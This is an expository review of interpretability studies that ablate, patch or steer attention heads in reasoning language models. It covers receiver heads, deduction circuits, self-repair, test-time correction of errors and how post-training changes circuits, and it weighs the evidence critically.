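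Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, and removing 512 control heads from the same layers lowered it by 26.8. About three-quarters of the loss would therefore have occurred without targeting receiver heads. The evidence that the remaining quarter is specific to receiver heads is modest, because Bogdan and colleagues tested three removal sizes, and correcting for that would put the result near the usual 5% significance threshold.

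The control was also not entirely random at this size. In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receivers, so there were too few others to remove for the control. In those layers, Bogdan and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest kurtosis, and some heads ended up in both groups. The overlap would shrink the measured gap, but choosing heads from the opposite end of the ranking could widen it.

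### Heads for single steps of a deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) got a clearer result by defining reasoning more narrowly in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. They gave models facts and rules, such as "A is true" and "If A then D", and asked whether another statement follows. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to write each step in a fixed notation that names the facts used, the rule applied and the result.

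Most tokens in such a solution are nearly certain, because the notation dictates them. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models hesitated mainly at three points: when choosing a fact, when deciding whether the step needs another fact, and when choosing a rule. They looked for the heads behind each choice with activation patching. For rule selection, they changed a rule in the prompt so that a different rule became the right choice. They then copied one head's output from the original run into the altered run and measured how far the probability of the original choice recovered. For $N$ pairs of prompts, the head's score is

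$$\text{average indirect effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^{\text{patched}} - p_i^{\text{altered}}\right)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one rule-selection head alone scored above 0.3. In the Qwen3 models, the best scored above 0.12.

Nguyen and colleagues then zeroed the top heads in these models and in Microsoft's Phi-4, during both prompt processing and answer generation. For rule selection, they removed the heads that scored highest for reading the rules and those that scored highest for choosing one. They removed five of each in most models and eight of each in Phi-4, or about 1% of all heads. As a control, they removed 3% of heads at random and averaged the results over three draws.

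The intact Qwen3-8B and Llama models got about 65% and 50% of reasoning steps right on these problems. Removing the 1% of heads lowered the share of correct steps more than removing the random 3% did. Removing the heads for all three choices, about 3% of the total, brought that share close to zero in every model. The same trend appeared on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two established logic tests, although Nguyen and colleagues had identified the heads using their own artificial problems.

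Without these heads, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, so it did no better than guessing. It still wrote solutions in the right notation, but with wrong steps. By contrast, the distilled 1.5B model without its TriviaQA heads could not even guess on GPQA.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the models on MMLU. Removing the heads for any one of the three choices lowered scores about as much as removing random heads. Removing all three sets lowered scores substantially more, although the paper's introduction describes the loss on general knowledge as slight. MMLU includes questions in mathematics and logic, so scores should fall somewhat even if the heads serve only deduction.

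Letter matching could also explain the results. In this notation, choosing a rule largely means finding the line of the prompt that contains the right letter. A head that matches letters would be essential for this and equally useful for looking up a name in a phone list. Removing the same heads during a lookup task that requires no deduction would show how much of their importance comes from matching alone. The random heads used as a control also came from all layers, so this control, like Zhang and colleagues', does not separate the effect of the heads from that of their layers.

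In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested models without letting them write out their reasoning. Given a prompt such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is", a model had to give the truth value immediately. Chen and colleagues used attention patterns to identify three kinds of heads. Splitting heads attend to the commas between parts of the problem, transmission heads gather information towards the end of each part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the words "True" and "False".

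They mean-ablated the top 8, 16, 32 or 64 heads of each kind and compared the results with those from ablating random heads that belonged to none of the three kinds. One measure was the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, which is 1 when the model gives the correct answer all the probability and 0 when it gives both answers the same probability. The table shows how much ablation changed this difference in Qwen3-14B when the facts came first in the prompt.

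| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Mixture of all three | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

Removing random heads never lowered the value, even when 64 were removed, but removing eight heads (0.5% of the model's heads) from any of the three groups did. Chen and colleagues describe fact-retrieval heads as at least as important as transmission heads in Qwen3, but in this setting the transmission heads mattered more when only 8 or 16 heads were removed.

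This separation did not carry over to the other model families. In Mistral-7B, random removal also did severe damage, so the losses from targeted removal are weak evidence about the heads' roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores stopped falling almost immediately. The intact model got 60.2% right with the facts first, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. For several of the targeted groups, it got 55.2% whether 8 or 64 heads were removed. Removing 64 heads of a targeted group lowered Mistral's score from 99.4% to 41.2%, and different groups gave the same figure. A model would get constant scores like these if it gave the same answer to every question. If that happened here, the ablation had disabled the answering mechanism, and the scores cannot be used to compare the heads' roles.

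Chen and colleagues suggest that heads separate more cleanly into roles when a model has more capacity than the task needs. Four models are too few to test this, and Qwen3 differs from the other two families in many ways besides capacity.

### Why most removals change little

If removing one head does not affect performance, the model may not use that head, or other heads may compensate for its loss. Removing many heads together can distinguish these cases because it eventually removes the heads that could compensate.

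A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a solution depends on $m$ different jobs, each done by $r$ interchangeable heads, and a researcher removes a random share $f$ of all heads. A job fails only if all $r$ of its heads are gone, which has a probability of about $f^r$. The chance that every job survives is then

$$P = (1-f^r)^m$$

With 100 jobs, the chances are:

| Share of heads removed | One head per job | Two heads per job | Three heads per job |
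|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 99% | over 99% |
| 7% | under 1% | 61% | 97% |
| 13% | under 1% | 18% | 80% |
| 27% | under 1% | under 1% | 14% |

Without backups, removing even 1% of heads would usually break something. With three heads per job, performance barely drops when 7% are removed, then falls quickly as more are removed, much like Mishra's pruning curve. These figures are only illustrative, because real heads overlap only partly and not every problem needs every job. Still, a model can be robust to random removal and collapse without one particular head if a few of its jobs have no backup.

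Bogdan and colleagues found direct evidence that heads overlap in the sentences they attend to. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' attention to each sentence was 0.60, and even among randomly selected heads it was 0.45. If one receiver head is missing, many others still attend to much the same sentences, which may be why removing 128 of them had so little effect.

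Grouped-query attention is another source of overlap, because the remaining heads in a group still use the same keys and values. But each head has its own queries and output weights, so the others cannot automatically replace a missing one. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the other three heads in the group evidently did not make up for the loss.

A model can also recover through self-repair, in which later components respond to the loss of an earlier one by partly compensating for it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. This happened even though the model had not been trained with components randomly switched off.

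Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads across several model families on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the right next token with how much that score falls when the head is gone:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{observed drop}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score, and neurons in a later MLP respond by subtracting 0.8. With the head removed, the neurons stop subtracting, so the score falls by 1.2 instead of 2.0, and self-repair is 0.8. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave this way. They also found that the rescaling step before the output contributes to self-repair. Neither mechanism requires the model to detect the deletion. If deleting a head shortens the residual stream's vector from 10 to 9, for example, rescaling enlarges everything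 that remains by about 11%.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, leaving the right token with a higher score than before the ablation.

These experiments scored single next tokens, while a reasoning model may write thousands. Zhang and colleagues come closer to that setting. They removed whole layers while models worked on GSM8K problems, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. If $c_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\tilde c_l^{(s)}$ is what it adds after an intervention on the earlier layer $s$, then

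$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert c_l - \tilde c_l^{(s)} \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

The changes tended to be largest when a middle layer was skipped. Skipping a middle layer only while the model processed the prompt still altered what later layers did once the model began generating text. But $D$ measures only the size of the change, so a later layer that compensates for the skipped layer can have the same value as one that is disrupted by its absence. To measure compensation, a researcher would also have to check whether the change makes correct next steps more likely.

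Written reasoning gives a model another chance to recover, because it can catch mistakes in its own text. Bogdan and colleagues describe a model that is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It initially works towards 20, then corrects the answer to 19 because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. A model could catch a mistake caused by a missing head in the same way, provided that the heads needed for checking are still there.

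### Reasoning or fluent writing?

Small faults also matter more in long solutions. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 4,208 tokens. Suppose removing a head adds a 0.01% risk of an unrecoverable error at each token. A five-token answer would avoid such an error 99.95% of the time, but a 4,208-token solution would avoid one only about 66% of the time. A head with a slight role in all writing could therefore look like a reasoning head because reasoning tests require so much writing.

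For this reason, a drop on GSM8K alongside a steady score on a short multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a head serves reasoning. A better comparison task would need an equally long output with little reasoning in it, such as copying out or translating several pages. Researchers would also need random heads, $R$, from the same layers as the selected heads, $S$. With $\Delta$ for the drop in a score, they could then calculate

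$$\left[\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}(S) - \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}(R)\right] - \left[\Delta_{\text{other}}(S) - \Delta_{\text{other}}(R)\right]$$

The first bracket shows whether the selected heads matter more to reasoning than other heads do. Subtracting the second removes any extra importance the selected heads have for writing in general. Each drop should be relative to the intact model's score on that task, since a low score has little room to fall.

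Nguyen and colleagues come closest to this design, which compares removing selected heads with removing random ones, on both a reasoning task and another task. Removing the heads behind a single choice hurt reasoning more than removing random heads did, while the difference on MMLU was near zero. When they removed all three sets of heads, both tasks suffered more than with random removal, so those heads serve more than deduction. Two other studies allow the comparison only on the reasoning task. The difference is about 10 points at 512 heads in Bogdan and colleagues' data, and 22 points (67 minus 45) in Mishra's 7B probe, which used a single random head as the control. For the layer-35 heads in Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues report only the drop from removing them, with no random-head comparison.

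Counting readable answers, as Mishra did for the pruned models, helps to separate the two kinds of failure. Doing the same count for the layer-35 heads would take very little work. If the model still wrote orderly solutions but with wrong steps without one of these heads, the case for calling that head a reasoning head would be much stronger.

AIR, a data-selection method presented at ICML 2026, disables the heads it identifies as critical to reasoning to create a weakened copy of a model. It then compares the two models' losses on each candidate training example and favours the examples on which the weakened model does much worse. If the disabled heads also support fluent writing in general, AIR will tend to favour text that is hard to write without them, even if it contains little reasoning.

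## Why can removing a head correct a wrong answer?

A head that helps a model with most of its writing can still make it choose the wrong token at particular points. Switching the head off only at those points could correct the solution and avoid most of the damage of removing it completely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for such heads in four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, which switches off single heads for one token at a time, raised accuracy in 26 of 28 combinations of model and task.

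### Errors in long solutions

Li and colleagues studied why models fail when a problem needs more steps than usual, even when they can do each step. They used seven tasks whose length they could adjust: tracking coin flips, joining the last letters of words, multiplying large numbers, adding and subtracting a long row of numbers, counting objects, and tracing two short Python programs.

Even small risks of error add up over a long solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 48.3% of the coin problems with 50 flips or non-flips. If every step carried the same risk and any mistake spoiled the answer, the model would err in only 1.4% of steps.

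The researchers sorted the mistakes in each task into five to nine types according to where they occur in a solution. One or two types usually accounted for most of the mistakes. In the 50-step coin problems, 78.6% of Qwen2.5's errors were wrong names. When it multiplied three-digit by six-digit numbers, 96.3% of its errors came from skipping a digit or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places. The dominant types became more common as the problems grew longer, while the others stayed roughly level.

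Li and colleagues hypothesize that extra steps make heads interfere with one another more. But a model has to recall a name at every step of a coin problem, so wrong names would become more common in longer problems even if the risk of error at each step stayed the same. The classification is still useful because it identifies particular tokens at which to compare correct and wrong predictions.

### Heads that support different tokens

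Suppose a coin starts heads up. Matthew doesn't flip it, Ethan flips it, Jack doesn't flip it and Samuel flips it, so it ends heads up. At the second step, the model should write "Ethan". If it writes "Jack" instead, it then copies Jack's action, leaves out Ethan's flip and concludes that the coin ends tails up.

To find the heads behind such an error, Li and colleagues zeroed each head in turn at every position of the text so far, $x$. They then measured how the next-token probabilities, $p$, changed:

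$$g(a_i) = p(x) - p(x \mid a_i = 0)$$

If the model gives "Jack" a probability of 0.8 and "Ethan" 0.2, and removing a head swaps these probabilities, then $g$ is +0.6 for "Jack" and −0.6 for "Ethan". The head was raising the probability of "Jack", the wrong name, and lowering that of "Ethan", the right one.

They sorted heads into four kinds by comparing ten correct predictions with ten wrong ones at the same kind of position.

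| Kind of head | Effect of removing it | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Almost eliminates the original prediction, whether right or wrong | earliest layers |
| Correct-processing | Makes a correct prediction less likely | early to middle layers |
| Erroneous-processing | Makes a wrong prediction less likely | early to middle layers |
| Answer-writing | Makes the predicted token less prominent in the residual stream right after the head's layer | middle to late layers |

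Answer-writing heads need a separate measure because they act directly on the residual stream near the end of the computation. Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream partway through the model and converts it into token probabilities with the model's own output matrix. If $f(h)[t]$ is the probability of token $t$ that this gives for a vector $h$, the head's score is

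$$s(a_i) = \frac{f(h_{mid})[t] - f(h_{mid} - a_i)[t]}{f(h_{mid})[t]}$$

A head scores 0.8 if removing it cuts this probability from 0.10 to 0.02. The strongest answer-writing heads in Qwen2.5 score about the same on the coin task.

Correct and wrong predictions shared six of their top ten answer-writing heads. In the wrong predictions, the output of two of these heads contained strong signals for both names. The wrong name ranked higher, with an average rank of 2.5 across the whole vocabulary, compared with 4.3 for the right name. The right answer was therefore still available late in the computation.

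The processing heads overlapped much less. Ten basic heads, eight in layer 0 and two in layer 3, were necessary for both correct and wrong predictions. The other heads used for correct predictions were almost entirely different from those used for wrong ones.

Removing any one of four erroneous-processing heads (heads 0, 1 and 7 in layer 0 and head 14 in layer 13) raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 on the ten wrong predictions. This exaggerates their effect, because the researchers had picked the best of 784 heads using the same ten cases. They therefore also tested 100 new wrong predictions and 300 correct ones for the coin task, and the same numbers for multiplication. Removing a single head again corrected many of the errors and largely preserved the correct predictions, but the paper shows these results only as distributions, without counts.

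The ten heads whose removal most helped the right token were the same ten that Li and colleagues had already classed as erroneous-processing. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because when two tokens hold nearly all the probability, as in the example with Jack and Ethan, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

After correcting the errors, Li and colleagues searched for the correct-processing heads again. Of the top 15, 14 were the same as for predictions that had been correct from the start. They conclude that the model already had a working route to the right answer and that the erroneous-processing heads were suppressing it. However, it is unclear whether the 15 include the ten basic heads. If all ten are included, they would match anyway, and the evidence for a shared route would be that four of the other five match.

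### Test-time correction of reasoning

To correct errors as a model writes, a program has to decide when to intervene and which head to remove. For each model, Li and colleagues shortlisted heads that were involved in many types of error across five of the tasks. The shortlists contain 8 heads for Qwen2.5-7B, 9 each for Phi-3 and Qwen3-8B, and 10 for Llama-3-8B.

They also trained a classifier to choose from the shortlist. It is a small language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on errors from about 20,000 problems for each of the five tasks. The label for each error listed the heads whose removal would correct the token.

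Their method, test-time correction of reasoning (TCR), then works as follows for each new token:

1. Compute the model's next-token probabilities $p_t$ and their entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$.
2. If $H$ is at most 0.3, choose the token as usual.
3. If $H$ is above 0.3, give the text so far to the classifier and take the three heads it ranks highest.
4. Predict the token three times, each time with a different one of these heads zeroed.
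5. Write the token that wins a majority vote, restore all the heads and continue.

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The split of 0.8 and 0.2 between Jack and Ethan has an entropy of 0.50, so it triggers a correction. If removing the first two heads leads to "Ethan" and removing the third leads to "Jack", the program outputs "Ethan".

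For Qwen2.5, the classifier chose a head whose removal corrected the token in 79.6% of test errors from the five training tasks and 53.4% of errors from the other two. For Llama-3, the figures were 80.8% and 35.5%. The classifier therefore learned something that carries over to new tasks, although much less reliably in Llama-3.

### Results

Each test used about 100 problems per task, and Li and colleagues averaged the accuracy over three runs. They also tested TCR with an oracle that identifies exactly which tokens are wrong. The table gives the averages over all seven tasks.

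| Model | Unmodified | DoLa | TCR | TCR with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 42.6% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

These gains are better supported than those in *Thinking Sparks!*. Even if each problem counts as a single attempt, the standard error of the difference for Qwen2.5 is about 2.5 points, so its gain of 6.8 points is 2.7 standard errors. The gains for Phi-3 and Llama-3 also exceed two standard errors. Qwen3 gained only 1.6 points, about one standard error, partly because it already scored above 90% on four of the tasks.

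The oracle results show how much more the method could do if it could find every error. But they overstate what removing heads contributes, because knowing that a token is wrong helps by itself. Even with the oracle, Llama-3 solved none of the multiplication problems.

Without the oracle, the entropy threshold misses many errors because Qwen2.5 is usually very confident when it writes a wrong name, only slightly less so than when it writes a right one. Its wrong names in coin problems had an average entropy of 0.097, equivalent to a 98% to 2% split between two tokens. Since entropy cannot be negative, at most about a third of those errors can have been above the threshold of 0.3. TCR raised accuracy on this task by 12.1 points, just over a third of the 32.9 points gained with the oracle.

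DoLa, the rival method in the table, compares the model's final predictions with those from earlier layers to reduce factual errors. Li and colleagues ran it with a setting that makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. That may have put DoLa at a disadvantage, since these tasks require the model to repeat names and numbers. For example, DoLa lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 53.1% to 29.5% on a task that required joining letters into a growing string.

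Another comparison tests whether it is enough to replace the doubtful token by forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another. Resampling helped slightly on the coin problems but substantially hurt performance on multiplication and one of the programming tasks. The result favours TCR, but resampling has a built-in disadvantage because when the entropy threshold flags a correct token, resampling has to replace it with a wrong one, whereas TCR can keep it.

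Choosing heads at random also worked less well than using the classifier on the three tasks where Li and colleagues compared them. The random choices may have come from the shortlist, as they did when the researchers tested the classifier alone. If so, the choice among harmful heads matters, but we can't tell from this comparison how well TCR would work with arbitrary heads from the same layers.

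They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 itself to produce the correct tokens at the points where it had gone wrong, using the same problems they had used to train the classifier. This raised its average accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 48.5% for TCR.

The gains were smaller on the more varied problems in Big-GSM, which are word problems like those in GSM8K but with more steps. Using classifiers trained only on the five artificial tasks, TCR raised accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 52.5% to 53.9% for Phi-3. On the original seven tasks, TCR raised the average accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 60.1% to 64.5%.

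A smaller experiment used the distilled 7B model that Park and colleagues also tested. For each of three tasks, Li and colleagues used ten wrong predictions to identify one harmful head, then removed it whenever the entropy exceeded 0.4. Average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the solutions became 13.6% shorter. If each task again had about 100 problems, the rise in accuracy is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the method works in a model trained for long reasoning.

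Researchers can also steer a head instead of removing it, by adding a chosen vector to its output. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) reports that the outputs of some heads drift in a recognisable direction during wrong solutions. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many heads carry a signal of whether an answer is correct, but that changing this signal affects the model's output in only a few of them.

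Detecting an error this way may not be enough to correct it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering heads gave no consistent improvement on 256 test problems. In the best result shown, steering corrected five answers. One method that steered all 22 available heads corrected three answers but made seven correct answers wrong.

### Useful heads that cause errors

Researchers had found heads that make the right answer less likely in much simpler tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the model should name "Mary" as the person receiving it. Several heads copy the right name to the output. Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, lower the score of the name they attend to. When the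 researchers replaced these two heads' outputs with outputs from sentences about unrelated people, the model favoured the right name more strongly.

These "negative name-mover heads" lowered the model's confidence, but it still ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge. Training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so lowering confidence can be worthwhile.

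*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, does in ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that token's score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

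Copy suppression lowers the model's average loss, and removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Suppressing repeated words usually helps, but it doesn't help in the sentences about Mary and John, because the right answer is always a name that has already appeared.

A simple calculation shows why training would keep such a head. Suppose a model has to choose between a repeated word and a new one. Without the head, it gives the repeated word a probability of 73%. With the head, it gives it 27%. If the new word is right, the head raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, which lowers the loss by 1. If the repeated word is right, the head raises the loss by 1. When the new word is right 80% of the time, the average change in loss is

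$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (+1) = -0.6$$

Training reinforces the head because the head lowers the average loss. Removing it would correct the model's first choice in 20% of cases and make it wrong in the other 80%. Removing the head would look like a great improvement on a test drawn only from the 20%.

The same thing can happen with heads that copy. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next, which helps a model learn from examples in its prompt. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with false answers. In the early layers, the models' predictions were similar to those with correct examples, but after a certain layer they became steadily less accurate. Some late-layer heads, which the paper calls false induction heads, were copying the false information. Removing them reduced the loss of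 accuracy.

However, an answer that looks false may follow an unfamiliar rule. In base 8, for instance, 7 + 1 is written 10. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that the heads involved in copying false answers also help models with base-8 addition and a cipher task. According to the paper, zeroing these heads to make a model more truthful could damage those abilities.

Removing a few more heads can turn an improvement into a decline. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved its performance on some simple pattern tasks, but removing more than three left it practically unable to detect the patterns.

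Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a text classifier that detects prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. They removed the six heads with the most influence on correctly detected attacks. On 30,000 examples, the model then correctly classified 50 more harmless prompts but missed 257 more attacks. They also found that the same head could push the model towards either verdict, depending on the prompt.

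### One token or every token

TCR removes a head for a single uncertain token, while Park and colleagues removed heads for every entire solution. The model could easily need a head over an entire solution even if removing it for one uncertain token helps.

Li and colleagues list head 11 in layer 3 of Qwen2.5 as a basic head for the coin task. Removing it almost eliminates the model's prediction on that task, whether right or wrong. Yet they also removed it to correct skipped digits in multiplication. Head 3 in layer 0 is also basic for the coin task and on the shortlist for removal. Permanently removing either head might correct some multiplication errors, but it would ruin the model's performance on coin problems.

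Permanent removal can also lower the score on the very task where the head causes errors, because a model writes far more right tokens than wrong ones. Let $w$ be the share of steps that the intact model gets wrong, $r$ the share of those that removal corrects, and $b$ the share of right steps that it spoils. The model makes fewer errors after permanent removal only if

$$w\,r > (1-w)\,b$$

On the 50-step coin problems, $w$ is about 1.4%. Suppose removing a head corrects 80% of the wrong steps. The next table shows how the score would depend on the share of right steps it makes wrong, again assuming that steps are independent and any wrong step makes the answer wrong.

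| Head removed | Right steps spoiled | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| never | none | 48% |
| at wrong steps only | none | 86% |
| at every step | 1% | 53% |
| at every step | 2% | 32% |

Permanent removal lowers the score if it spoils more than about 1.2% of the correct steps. The check on 300 correct predictions for each task is too small to rule this out. Even if removing the head had changed none of the 300, the true rate of damage could be as high as 1%. Those 300 were also all at one kind of position, and the removal could affect many other tokens in a solution.

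Li and colleagues report no results for permanent removal, so their experiments do not show whether it would raise a model's score. Removing a head would produce a real gain of the kind Park and colleagues describe only if the head caused more errors than it prevented across an entire test. This is more likely on a narrow test, or one unlike the model's training data, than on a broad one.

The experiments also do not show how these heads arose. Li and colleagues tested only post-trained models, not their base versions. Head 7 in layer 0 causes errors on the coin task in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the distilled 7B model, which belong to the same family but had different post-training. The head's effect may come from pretraining, but confirming that would require testing the base models.

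## Does post-training create new heads or reuse old ones?

Post-training changes the weights of a model's heads but never adds a head, so a "new" reasoning head is an old head whose role has changed. Suppose a head in the base model copies the value of $x$ to the current token. After training, it might copy the same value more strongly, or it might copy the solution's plan instead. Only the second change would give the head a new role, but the circuit analysis could classify the head as "emergent" in either case.

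A head can become more important while its own weights stay the same if earlier layers change to provide more useful input, or if later layers start to use its output.

### How heads enter and leave the circuit

Park and colleagues built a circuit every 100 training steps and recorded its emergent heads, meaning those missing from the base model's circuit. During SFT, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the last checkpoint. They were mainly in the middle and late layers. In the distilled model, emergent heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, even though the SFT run was supposed to approximate distillation.

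GRPO added fewer emergent heads, and many of them later dropped out of the circuit. Their number rose and fell roughly with the accuracy reward. At step 2,500 of the run on OpenR1-Math-220k, the circuit had only one emergent head, so the published count of 19 for that run probably comes from an earlier checkpoint or combines several checkpoints.

GRPO makes whole answers more or less likely, which can change any of the model's weights, but no step evaluates individual heads. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe the changes in heads during training as a search, in which GRPO tries out heads, keeps those that raise the reward and prunes the rest. They don't report removing each head soon after it appears to check whether the reward falls, a test that would be needed to show that heads stay because they raise the reward.

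Step size could explain part of the contrast, since the SFT learning rate was 40 times that of the main GRPO run. Large steps can push a head's score far past the circuit's cutoff, while small steps may leave it close to the cutoff. Suppose a head's true score is 0.09 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The head would pass the cutoff of 0.1 at about 31% of checkpoints, or 8 out of 25, even without any search. A head with a true score of 0.20 would pass at nearly all of them. Park and colleagues also ran GRPO at half the SFT learning rate and plotted the resulting heads, but they do not discuss how the pattern changed.

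But step size cannot be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues used an even smaller learning rate for GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, yet many more heads joined the circuit after step 500. These heads were spread over the early and middle layers, like those that emerged in the same model during SFT. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama starts out weaker at mathematics, so GRPO has to improve a broader range of skills. They call this a correlational observation, and two models are too few to test it.

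Heads can also enter a circuit without any training. Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning on and off, which changes the text but not the weights. They found many heads in the circuit with reasoning off that were missing with it on. Post-training also changes the text that a model writes, so some emergent heads may have entered the circuit only because the text changed.

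About two-thirds of the baseline's circuit heads stay in the circuit after distillation. The two circuits share about 37 of the 88 heads that appear in at least one, a Jaccard index of 0.42. When Méloux and colleagues built circuits for a single model from resampled prompts, the average index was only 0.56. Their figure is for edges in simpler tasks, so it is not a direct benchmark, but resampling could explain some of the turnover here too. Park and colleagues would need to compare two circuits from the same model before attributing all of the turnover to training.

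### Measuring the change in importance

Park and colleagues' graded measure, $E$, is the change in a head's share of total importance divided by the sum of its shares before and after training, so it depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A head whose share doubles gets 0.33 and one whose share triples gets 0.5, however unimportant the head was at the start.

Because the shares always sum to 1, a head's $E$ also depends on what happens to the other heads. Suppose a model has only three heads, and training changes only the third:

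| Head | Importance before | Importance after | Share before | Share after | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.69 |

Heads A and B are as important as before, but their $E$ is negative because head C now accounts for a larger share of the total. A head can therefore have a negative $E$ even if training did not weaken it. The +0.69 also does not show whether head C performs its old function more strongly or a different function.

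For SFT and GRPO, Park and colleagues average $E$ over several checkpoints. Values of +0.8 at one checkpoint and −0.8 at another cancel out, so a head that keeps entering and leaving the circuit can have the same average as one that never changes.

### The case for reuse

Some of the most detailed evidence for reuse comes from a much simpler task than competition mathematics. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a description of seven boxes and asked what one of them contains. If the prompt states that the apple is in Box F and ends with "Box F contains the", the next token should be "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

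One study tested Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, on arithmetic. In Llama-7B, it found a circuit of 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy with all other heads mean-ablated. The study then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and mean-ablated the rest.

| Model | All heads | Llama-7B's 72 heads only | Random heads only |
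|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The original model's circuit of 72 heads still works after fine-tuning. Training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy by 16 points. The 72 heads alone scored higher than the whole original model, by 7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat, so the old circuit accounts for less than half of the improvement.

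When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. Park and colleagues would call the other hundred or so emergent. Prakash and colleagues see them as additions to an existing mechanism, because the larger groups of heads still did the same jobs, such as tracking the position of the right object and fetching its name. The two teams therefore disagree partly about what to call an added head that does the same job as existing ones.

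Park and colleagues reply that their setting is different because they trained only on mathematics and their models write out their reasoning. They found heads that were negligible in the base model but critical after post-training. They conclude that the amount of reorganisation depends strongly on the task and the training method.

That is plausible, since naming an object takes one token and solving an AIME problem can take thousands. But Goat and FLoat were trained on mathematics too, and Park and colleagues' own ablations cast doubt on the claim that emergent heads were negligible in the base model. Removing these heads from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered its AIME'24 score almost as much as removing base-model heads did. Prakash and colleagues also used the same kind of prompts for every model, whereas Park and colleagues' swapped openings may have exaggerated the difference between their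 circuits.

There is less disagreement about GRPO. Park and colleagues agree that it mainly makes better use of existing pathways, and they cite *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, in which Rajani, Gema and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT. Rajani and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with similar settings, so their comparison is fairer than one with a 40-fold difference in learning rate. Reinforcement learning produced small gains in mathematics, while SFT produced larger gains but did more damage to other abilities.

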